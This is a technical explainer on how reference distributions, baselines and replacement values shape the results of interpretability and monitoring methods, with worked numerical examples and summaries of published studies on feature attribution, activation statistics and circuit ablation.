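# Reference distributions in interpretability and monitoring tools

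## What a reference distribution is and where tools use one

In AI research, a reference distribution is the data, real or implied, against which a tool compares the input or internal state it is explaining or judging. Interpretability tools help researchers work out how a model arrives at an output by examining the numbers inside it. Monitoring tools check a model while people are using it and raise an alarm when a reading looks wrong. Both rely on comparisons that are easy to overlook. If an analyst reports that the word "excellent" raised a model's rating of a review, the analyst is comparing that rating with the one the model gives when other text replaces the word. If a monitor flags an internal state as unusual, it is comparing that state with the states the model produced on some collection of text. Somebody chose the replacement text and the collection, often by accepting the software's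 default, and a different choice can change the result for the same model and input.

### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, it maintains a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. In the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, which it uses to predict the next token.

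What happens in between is largely addition. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, each layer computes two updates and adds them to the running total:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The attention part mostly carries information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. Because attention draws on earlier tokens, "bank" has different activations after a sentence about rivers and after a sentence about loans.

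An activation is a list of numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a vector w, usually of length one. The projection w·h, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, measures how far the activation h extends along that direction. Many tools assume that a concept such as "refusal" corresponds to a direction and that the projection onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues list enough counterexamples to call this assumption a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

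### Pretraining text and chat

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. SlimPajama is an open example of a pretraining corpus. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the layers of several models using 16 million SlimPajama tokens, drawn from two web-crawl collections, scientific papers, GitHub code, StackExchange and Wikipedia. None of these six sources consists of conversations with an AI assistant.

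A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further on conversations. According to Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates*, it still continues a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the list of messages into that sequence and inserts special markers to show who is speaking. The guide shows two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, that use different markers, and it states that using the wrong ones would make performance drastically worse. Some templates also add text that the user didn't write. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces two examples. Qwen2.5's template opens by telling the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and Llama 3.1's puts a knowledge cut-off and a date before the user's message. The same question therefore reaches the model as a different sequence in a chat window than on a web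 page, and the activations on the shared words can differ.

### One activation, two scores

The output of any tool of this sort depends on a reference statistic as well as on the input or activation that the user wants to know about. A reference statistic is a number, vector or matrix that the developer estimated on reference data and stored in the tool. It usually stays the same from run to run, while the input changes.

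A monitor might score an activation h as w·(h − μ), where w is a direction for some kind of bad behaviour and μ is the average activation over the reference data, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds 1. The choice of reference data can then determine whether the same model behaviour raises an alarm. In an invented example, h projects to 3.0 on w. If the developer computed μ on pretraining text and μ projects to 1.0, the score is 2.0 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the developer computed μ on ordinary chats and μ projects to 2.8, the score is 0.2 and the monitor raises no alarm.

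For a linear score like this one, a change of mean is easy to correct. Since w·(h − μ) equals w·h − w·μ, and w·μ is the same for every input, changing the mean has the same effect as moving the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm when the raw projection w·h passes 2.0 under the pretraining mean and 3.8 under the chat mean. The inputs keep their order, so an operator can restore the same alarms by adjusting the threshold by 1.8.

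With cosine similarity, a new threshold cannot correct for a change in the mean, because the change can reorder the activations. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors by dividing their dot product by their lengths, and subtracting a mean changes the activations' lengths. Let w be (1, 0), and let activations A and B be (3, 4) and (4, 3). With a mean of zero, their cosines with w are 0.6 and 0.8, so B ranks higher. Subtracting a mean of (0, 4) turns A into (3, 0), with a cosine of 1, and B into (4, −1), with a cosine of about 0.97, so A ranks higher. The linear scores stay at 3 and 4 because this mean has no component along w.

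The effect matters in practice because activations in real models are not centred on zero. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) cites earlier work as finding that GPT-2 Small and BERT, two early language models, have non-zero mean activations at every layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, the centre of the average token representations lies 35 units from the origin at the start of the network and 379 at the end. At the end, a typical token's average is only about 0.3 times as far from the centre as the centre is from the origin, so the averages all lie in roughly the same direction from the origin.

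In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small open model, into clusters. The average cosine similarity between cluster centres was 0.362 before they subtracted the mean and 0.002 afterwards. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) shows how easily a raw cosine similarity can mislead. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of one word suggests that context hardly affects the word's representation, provided that random words average about zero. If random words average 0.99, then 0.95 is low and suggests that context has a large effect.

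### A wrong average, a wrong spread, a missing case

The monitor's trouble arose because the reference data and the deployment distribution, the inputs and outputs that the model handles in real use, had different averages. Averages can also differ because of the length of the texts. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that the activation at the first position in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B is about 14 times as long as a typical activation at later positions. In a plain average over positions, that token adds a vector 1.4 times the typical length for a ten-token prompt, but only 0.014 times the typical length for a thousand-token document. Two developers who average over every token will therefore store different means if one uses short prompts and the other uses long articles, whatever the texts are about.

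Even with the right average, the spread of the reference data can be wrong for the job. Some monitors measure how unusual an activation is by a distance that takes account of how much each coordinate normally varies:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across the reference data. When the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each squared deviation by that coordinate's variance. Suppose the mean is zero and both variances are 1. Activation C at (3, 0) is then at distance 3 and activation D at (0, 2) is at distance 2, so C looks more unusual. If the first coordinate has a variance of 9 in chat, C's distance falls to 1 and D looks more unusual. Changing the mean can also reverse the order. With both variances at 1, a mean of (3, 0) puts C at distance zero and D at 3.6. A model's spread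 also depends on which text and which tokens are measured. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports the variation in activation length for each corpus, and separately for the last prompt token, all prompt tokens and generated tokens. Statistics from prompt tokens depended strongly on position, while those from generated tokens were steadier.

A reference can also lack the relevant cases, which is harder to fix. Statisticians call the region where a distribution has data its support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) examines what happens when new data falls outside the support of the old data. Any relation between inputs and labels there would fit the old data, so nobody can estimate from the old data how much the relation has changed. An earlier paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate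 and Concept Shifts* (2025), notes that some theories exclude this problem with assumptions such as "positivity" in causal inference and "support overlap" in importance sampling.

If no document in the reference data contains a chat marker, a coordinate that changes only after such markers has zero variance, and the distance formula divides by zero. Adding more web pages without markers would leave the variance at zero. An engineer can avoid the division by zero by adding a small constant to every variance, but then the constant determines how strange a chat looks.

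### Compared with what?

Some tools have no single correct reference distribution, because the choice of reference is part of the question being asked. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use the example of grading software that gives a student's work a B+. The natural comparison is with work that got an A−, the next grade up, and comparing it with all the submissions explains something else. They argue that the reference distribution should be an explicit input chosen by the person asking, not an implementation detail. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) similarly describes each of the rival reference distributions for one attribution method as "the right answer to a different question".

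The result of an experiment on a model's internals also depends on the reference chosen. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a model on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting some of its activations with ones saved from another prompt. Two valid choices for that other prompt locate different parts of the model. Using "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark, while using an Italian version of the original prompt locates the parts that handle language.

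In other cases, tools use reference data to estimate a quantity, and the estimate can be wrong. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make the distinction precise for circuits, the sets of model components that produce a given behaviour. A component's importance is an expected value over a distribution of prompts, each paired with an altered version, and researchers approximate it by averaging over a finite sample. Drawing a new sample shows how noisy the estimate is, while altering the prompts in a different way changes the quantity being estimated.

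The noise can be large. Merrick and Taly give an example from a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. With 100 reference cases, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hour of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so even the sign of the effect was unknown. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1. More data or a better estimator can reduce this kind of error, but neither settles which question to ask. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that their improved method made circuits much more stable when they drew a new batch of prompts from the same distribution, but rephrasing the prompts still changed the circuits. They attribute this to different phrasings activating different circuits in the model.

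Many reference statistics serve both purposes. In the invented monitor, 2.0 is the correct distance from average web text but a bad estimate of the distance from an average chat. Using ten times as much web text would estimate the web average more precisely, but the chat estimate would still be off by 1.8.

### What the tools store

A stored statistic can take the form of a matrix. The Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of words, consists of one matrix per layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* obtains each matrix by averaging, over 1,000 prompts from a pretraining-like distribution, the effect of small changes in the activation. The averaging separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses it in one passage, so the choice of prompts helps define what the lens measures.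 *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "corpus conditionality" for the way such a reading can depend on the text used to fit the lens, even when the activation stays the same. People who use a lens later may have had no part in choosing that text. For example, *REVEAL* (2026), a study of models working as agents, uses existing lenses without refitting them on the agents' own records.

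Sparse autoencoders are networks that rebuild an activation from a few active units called latents. They learn by minimising their average error over a large corpus, as Barez and colleagues explain, so common kinds of text influence them most. Latents are also labelled using text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) drew the examples for its labels from the Pile, C4, code and Wikipedia in turn. A steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, is often an average difference between two sets of prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used 500 training pairs per dataset.

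| Tool | What it stores | Customary reference data |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A baseline input, or a background sample of inputs | A black image, an empty string, or rows from the model's own dataset |
| Ablation and activation patching | A replacement value for a component's output | Zeros, the average over a dataset, or a run on an altered prompt |
| Steering vector | A mean-difference vector | Pairs or sets of contrasting prompts |
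| Centred cosine similarity and covariance-based distance | A mean activation, and for the distance a covariance matrix | General text, or examples that the developer takes to be normal |
| Lens | A map for each layer | Pretraining-like text |
| Sparse autoencoder | Encoder and decoder weights, plus a label for each latent | A large general corpus, and the passages in it that activate each latent most |
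| Probe (a small classifier trained on activations) | Weights and an offset | Labelled examples, often curated or synthetic |
| Alarm on a monitor | A threshold | A validation set, or a sample of traffic presumed harmless |

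## Baseline inputs in feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence, by scoring how much each part raised or lowered the output. Scoring a part means comparing the output with and without it. Most models cannot process an input with a part missing, so the analyst supplies a baseline input to represent its absence. The scores then describe how the output changes from the baseline to the real input.

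### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients, one of the best-known attribution methods, in 2017. The calculation starts at the baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input x, through blends of the two. At each blend, the software computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output f changes as each feature changes. It averages the gradients along the line and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has moved:

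attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

The averaging addresses a weakness of using only the gradient at the input. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, repeat an example from the 2017 paper in which the output equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x appears not to matter. On the line from a baseline of 0 to the input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

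The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software adds up gradients at a finite number of points, so users compare the attributions' sum with this difference to check whether they used enough points. Completeness holds for every baseline, so it doesn't help users choose one.

The function f = 2a + b outputs 3 at the input (1, 1), and its gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b everywhere. With a baseline of (0, 0), both features differ from the baseline by 1, so the attributions are 2 and 1. They sum to 3 − 0, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 0), a does not differ from the baseline, so the attributions are 0 and 1, which sum to 3 − 2. Changing only the baseline reduces a's share of the total attribution from two thirds to zero.

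The same multiplication explains why a black baseline gives black pixels no credit. A black pixel has the value 0 in both the image and the baseline, so its attribution is zero however steep the gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) reports that an image classifier's attributions for "killer whale" did not highlight the black parts of the whale. It also describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's warning, although such a reading would be fatal. The method's inventors knew about this behaviour and considered it part of what a baseline is, since an absent feature should get no credit. It becomes a problem when the value used to represent absence is also meaningful in the data, as in these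 two examples.

### Ways to represent a missing feature

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several replacements for the black image, each based on a different assumption about what a missing pixel looks like.

| Baseline | What it assumes about a missing pixel | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | It has that colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| The valid image furthest from the input | It has the value most unlike its real one | The baseline contains a lot of information about the input |
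| A blurred copy of the input | It resembles its surroundings | Pixels that match their neighbours get little credit |
| Uniform random noise | It could have any valid value, whatever its neighbours are | A random value may match the real one, and that pixel gets no credit |
| Gaussian noise centred on the input | It has a value scattered around its real one | The same chance matches occur |
| Images from the training data | It has a value that occurs in real images | The average needs many samples to settle |

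Choosing the baseline that produces the most sensible-looking picture can be misleading. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate this with a set of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner indicates the correct label. A simple edge detector produces a convincing outline of the digit, but the network relies heavily on the corner. Integrated gradients averaged over training images highlighted the corner, which a viewer might well have dismissed as a mistake.

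The choice of baseline can also decide which attribution method appears to be best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three methods on 500 photographs using the DiffID score, where higher is better. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Guided integrated gradients, which takes a different path to the input, scored 0.254, 0.332 and 0.288 with the same baselines. The paper's spectral method scored 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314, which was highest with the zero and blurred baselines but second to the guided method with the average colour. Its scores also varied least, so a better path can reduce the dependence on the baseline.

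### Expected gradients and Shapley values

Expected gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues developed, replaces the single baseline with a distribution D, usually the training data. The software draws a baseline x′ from D and a random point on the line to the input, computes the gradient there, and averages over many draws:

attribution of feature i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)), with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

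In the example above, if half the baselines are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0), both features get an attribution of 1. These sum to 2, the gap between the output of 3 and the average baseline output of 1. No single colour or value is now invisible, but the analyst has to choose a distribution D instead of a single baseline x′. Payne, Patrick and Fernandez point out in *Visualizing and Generalizing Integrated Attributions* that the whole dataset is only one possible choice. They averaged an image classifier's gradients over neighbourhoods of radius 1, 500 and 2,000 around the input, and the resulting maps were visibly different.

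Shapley values also use a reference distribution. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Until a feature is added, the software replaces it with values from a background dataset. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a review of attribution in Earth science, notes that users of SHAP, the standard software, normally choose this dataset. SHAP's default version for decision trees instead uses the training distribution recorded in the trees, so its users may not notice that there is a reference.

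Researchers disagree about whether to draw the missing features independently of the features present or conditionally on them, so that the combination is realistic. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, are always equal in the data, and take each value half the time. The model is f = a and the input is (1, 1). The model outputs 1 on this input and 0.5 on average, so the attributions must sum to 0.5. Independent sampling assigns all of this to a, while conditional sampling assigns 0.25 to each feature, because knowing that b is 1 implies that a is 1.

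The best argument for independent sampling is that this model ignores b. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a person's postcode would be misled by a method that gives the postcode credit only because it correlates with income. The best argument for conditional sampling is that independent sampling feeds the model combinations that never occur, such as a = 1 with b = 0, where training did not constrain its output. A second model could match the first on every input except (1, 0), where it returns 11. Although the two models behave identically on all real data, independent sampling now attributes 3 to a and −2.5 to b, while conditional sampling still attributes 0.25 to each.

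Independent sampling is therefore better for finding out what function the model computes, and conditional sampling for finding out what each feature indicates about the model's output on realistic inputs. Conditional sampling also requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that Earth science data rarely allows a good estimate, and that nobody has yet measured how much independent sampling distorts attributions in realistic Earth system models. It describes one workaround, in which monsoon forecasters removed features until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more. That would be hard to do with text, where almost every word depends on the others.

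### The test of an explanation has a baseline too

Nobody knows the true attributions for a large neural network, so researchers usually test an explanation by changing the input according to its rankings. In a deletion test, they replace the highest-ranked pixels first and measure how quickly the model's score for its answer falls. In an insertion test, they start from an image that contains only replacement values, restore the highest-ranked pixels first and measure how quickly the score rises. Both tests need a replacement value, which is a second baseline.

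Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much this second baseline matters. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using the image classifier ResNet50 and over 2,000 images. They then repeated the test with other replacements, drawn from a set of 11 that included zeros, averages, noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, both on ResNet50 and on a second type of image model.

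They also proved that the problem arises in linear models, so a network's quirks are unlikely to explain it. When zeros replace the deleted features, integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, are among the methods that achieve the best possible deletion score. When uniform noise is added instead, the best methods are plain gradients and a smoothed version of them. For example, if f = 2a + b at (1, 3), setting a to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting b to zero lowers it by 3, so b matters more when features are zeroed. But adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output twice as much for a as for b, so a matters more when noise is added.

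Insertion rankings were much steadier across 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues do not regard this as a strength. An insertion test begins with an image unlike anything in the training data, and about 80% of the score builds up while the image is still in that state. Methods do well if they quickly restore something the model recognises, whichever replacement the test uses. In deletion tests, by contrast, about 80% of the score comes from images that are still fairly normal. No existing replacement both removed information effectively and kept the images realistic. Most also failed as blanks, because the model confidently predicted a class even when the whole image consisted of replacement values.

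A test that removes pixels can favour an explanation whose baseline resembles the values that replace them. Sturmfels and colleagues tested their baselines on 1,000 images and found that the training data and uniform noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test removed pixels by blurring them. They suggested that noise might do better if the test replaced pixels with noise, but did not run that test. A ranking of attribution methods is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value used in the test.

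### Choosing the baseline by its output

A blank-looking image may not be blank to the model, so a baseline can be defined by the model's prediction instead of the image's appearance. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a uniform prediction as the reference, in which a classifier with 1,000 classes gives each a probability of 0.001. The method starts from the real image and changes it in small steps, so that the prediction moves towards uniform along the shortest route between the two probability distributions. It then integrates the gradients along the image's path. The path produces the baseline image, so the user doesn't have to pick one.

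Martino and Tschiatschek compared the method with ten others on six image classifiers. One measure was whether the size of the attributions matches the change in the model's confidence as pixels are restored, and the method had the highest average on it for five of the six classifiers. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients. It did less well on the usual insertion and deletion scores. Among the existing methods, the best on those scores was one that integrates along a path of blurred images. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that the blur-based method may have benefited because their tests removed pixels by blurring.

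Their approach still involves some choices about the input. The path can stop before the prediction becomes uniform, and its course depends on penalties for rough images and limits on step size. Using a uniform prediction is also a choice, and they note that the reference could instead favour one alternative class, or a tie between two, if the user wants that contrast. For a language model, a uniform distribution would make a common word as likely as an obscure word fragment, which is not what a well-trained model should predict without context.

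Cui and Fan instead fix the baseline at the input. They treat it as part of the interpretation task, just as a car's speed is stated relative to something stationary. Their main example is an object detector that returns a position and a class score for each object. No image makes both outputs zero, and the detector detects objects even in an all-black image. They propose using the black image anyway and treating the model's outputs for it as the zero point.

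This usefully makes the comparison explicit. Their case for black is weaker. They argue that pixel values have a natural zero, but software often rescales images before the model receives them. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* makes the same point about climate data, where zero means average conditions rather than absence once researchers have standardised each variable as a departure from its usual level.

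### Padding, zeros and masks in language models

Integrated gradients cannot blend words directly, so for text it blends embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token. The baseline might be a vector of zeros, the average embedding, or the embedding of a padding token (which fills unused positions) or a mask token (which hides a word during training).

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, 2025) tested all four baselines on a RoBERTa-based model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, or a drive towards goals. They used about 4,700 tweets and sentences from four datasets. To judge each baseline, they removed the highest-ranked words or kept only those words, and measured the change in the model's score. The baseline made little difference overall, although the mask was consistently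 and significantly worse than zeros, padding and the average embedding, which performed about equally. They chose zeros, partly because the model's score for that baseline was usually closest to zero, so the attributions nearly added up to the text's score.

The result is only partly reassuring, because two baselines can earn the same average score while giving different credit to the words of a particular sentence. The mask baseline's poor performance is also surprising, since RoBERTa's original training included mask tokens throughout. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that a mask is the right baseline for a model that has learned to treat it as missing information. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens, with anywhere from none to all of the text masked. RoBERTa's training masked only a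 small share of each text, so a sentence made entirely of masks was unfamiliar to it, which may explain why the mask baseline did poorly.

Madsen and colleagues add that ordinary chat models, which predict one token after another, have no such baseline because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information. Even Steerling-8B's training only replaced whole tokens, so it did not include the points halfway between a mask's embedding and a word's embedding, although the paper describes the whole path as familiar to the model.

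Integrated gradients has a mixed record on models that predict the next token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, tested it on six such models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. The simpler gradient × input clearly beat integrated gradients in six of the twelve model-dataset pairs, and the two were about level in five. The largest gap was on Gemma-3 1B, where the log-probability fell by 1.56 with gradient × input, 0.69 with integrated gradients and 0.42 with randomly chosen tokens.

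The problem could come from an unfamiliar path from the baseline or from too few points sampled along it. Liu and colleagues used 20 points, whereas Aghababaei and colleagues needed about 300 before the error levelled off. The main test also used zeros as its replacement value, so it had its own baseline problem.

Some researchers use their software's default baseline. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used the default in Captum, a popular attribution library. For a related method, the paper replaced every token's ID with 0, the ID of whichever token comes first in a model's vocabulary.

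Chat makes choosing a baseline harder because much of the input is template text that the user didn't write. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, kept the template and special tokens in its baseline, replaced the user's text with padding and used a black image. This keeps the baseline closer to a real conversation. But any token whose embedding is the same in the baseline and the input gets no credit, just as a black pixel gets none when the baseline is a black image. If an analyst keeps a system prompt in the baseline and asks why a model refused a request, the system prompt will get a score of zero, even if it contains the instruction to refuse.

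Aghababaei et al. and Liu et al. compared baselines on tweets, reviews, stories, translations and word-prediction passages. Their results don't show which baseline works best for conversations or jailbreak attempts.

### Is baseline dependence a defect?

Merrick and Taly's example of the B+ grade suggests a defence of all these methods, which is that every explanation says why one thing happened rather than another, so attributions should change when the alternative changes. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues in which three baselines gave different explanations that were all useful and did not conflict. Their network estimated the average global temperature from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and they spread across the tropics and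 subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With the map for 2025, they explained a difference of only 0.3°C and were small everywhere.

The defence works here because a climate scientist might ask each of those questions. It is much weaker for a black image or a row of padding tokens, because few people want to know why a photograph of a whale differs from a black rectangle. The analyst uses the rectangle to represent the absence of information, and it can be a poor choice for that, as it is for the detector that finds objects in it.

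A clear contrast also doesn't determine how to divide the credit between features. For f = a × b, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), each feature gets 0.5 along the straight line between them. If a changes first and b second, a gets 0 and b gets 1. Both attributions satisfy completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also notes that paths starting at zero can pass through regions with no training data, where nothing constrains the gradients. Even with a well-chosen contrast, the attribution can therefore reflect the model's behaviour on inputs it will never receive.

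The defence also requires the user to know what the input is being compared with. Gradient × input has no baseline setting, but it approximates f(x) − f(0) and so compares the input with zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* recommends choosing the baseline to fit the question and reporting it with every attribution. For a chat model that refused a request, a suitable baseline might be the same conversation with a harmless request of equal length. The attributions would then explain why the model refused this request rather than the harmless one. Repeating the calculation with several harmless requests would show how much the attributions depend on that choice.

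## Replacement values in ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces parts of a model's computation rather than parts of its input, as feature attribution does. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the output of one component and measures how much the prediction changes. The component might be an MLP or an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in the attention part of a layer. Even leaving a component out amounts to replacing its output with zero, which is only one of many possible values, because each layer adds its outputs to a running total.

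### Zero, mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure a component's importance by the "ablation loss gap":

gap(a) = average over task prompts x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's prediction for prompt x, and M(x, a) is its prediction when the component's output is a. L is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The methods differ in their choice of a. In the table, A(x) is the component's normal output on prompt x.

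| Ablation | Replacement value on prompt x | Data it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None |
| Mean | The average of A(x′) over many prompts x′ | Usually the task dataset, sometimes a general corpus |
| Resample | A(x′) for one prompt x′ drawn at random | Usually the task dataset |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is an altered copy of x | Altered prompts, each paired with an original |
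| Counterfactual mean | The average of A(π(x′)) over many altered prompts | All the altered prompts together |
| Optimal | The constant a* with the smallest gap | The task dataset and the intact model's predictions on it |

Activation patching usually means counterfactual ablation, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's example of swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre. Zero ablation needs no dataset, but zero is still a reference value. Real activations are not centred on zero, so later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training.

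### What an average leaves in place

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the part of a component's contribution that varies across the dataset and keep the part that is constant.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 1 if the next word should be a person's name and 0 otherwise. The second is +1 for Mary, −1 for John and 0 otherwise. If half the prompts in a dataset call for Mary and half for John, the mean output is (1, 0). Mean ablation therefore keeps the information that a name comes next but removes which name it is. Resample ablation inserts (1, 1) or (1, −1), which also keeps that information but supplies the wrong name half the time. Zero ablation removes both pieces of information.

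The result also depends on the text used to compute the mean. In general text, perhaps one position in fifty calls for a name, so the mean would be about (0.02, 0), and mean ablation would be almost the same as zero ablation. Miller and colleagues advise using zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation to find one that takes the decision as given. Mean ablation serves that purpose only if the mean comes from prompts that all call for a name.

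### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

The best-known test case is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues traced by hand in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. Their dataset fills 15 sentence templates with two names, one of them repeated. A second set of prompts fills the same templates with three different names, so there is no right answer, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

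To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept its attention heads running and replaced the others with their averages over the three-name prompts, using a separate average for each token position. They then compared how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one:

recovery = (score of right name − score of wrong name in the ablated model) ÷ (the same difference in the full model) × 100%

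The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method and got very different results.

They replaced averages with activations from individual three-name prompts, and recovery fell. The fall was statistically significant when they ablated whole components, but not when they ablated connections between components. Recovery also rose steadily as they averaged over more three-name prompts. Both results may occur because the replacement contains names from the prompts used to make it, which mislead the circuit. Resampling is equivalent to averaging over a single prompt, so that prompt's names remain, whereas averaging over more prompts increasingly cancels the names out. Wang and colleagues used only about seven prompts per template, so a larger sample alone would have raised their score.

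Ablating connections raised recovery substantially. Replacing a component's output changes the input to every later component, while ablating a connection changes the input to only one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating the other connections at those positions is the closest test of their claim. The median recovery in that test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. The circuit was therefore missing something that weakens this preference.

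The result even depended on whether averaging or dividing came first. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 100%, while dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Dividing first also gave much higher figures on the real data. Recovery varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the 87% average describes many individual prompts badly.

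The same sensitivity appeared in two other published circuits. One, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When they resampled instead, accuracy was 0%. The replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so resampling added a wrong answer as well as removing the right one. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but this does not refute the researchers who found it, because they only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact.

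### When the ablation decides what belongs to the circuit

Miller and colleagues tested whether these disagreements are measurement error around a true circuit. They used a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because it was compiled from a short program instead of trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

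One connection runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the model uses it only for each token's position. Zero ablation destroys this information and makes the output wrong, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the signal with one from another input, where the third token is still in third place, so the output stays the same and the connection is left out of the circuit.

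Earlier researchers had included the connection in what they took to be the true circuit, and used the model to evaluate three automatic search methods. All three methods relied on resampling or an approximation of it, which could not detect that connection, so none recovered the full circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and evaluated all three against the circuit needed under resampling, and every method scored perfectly.

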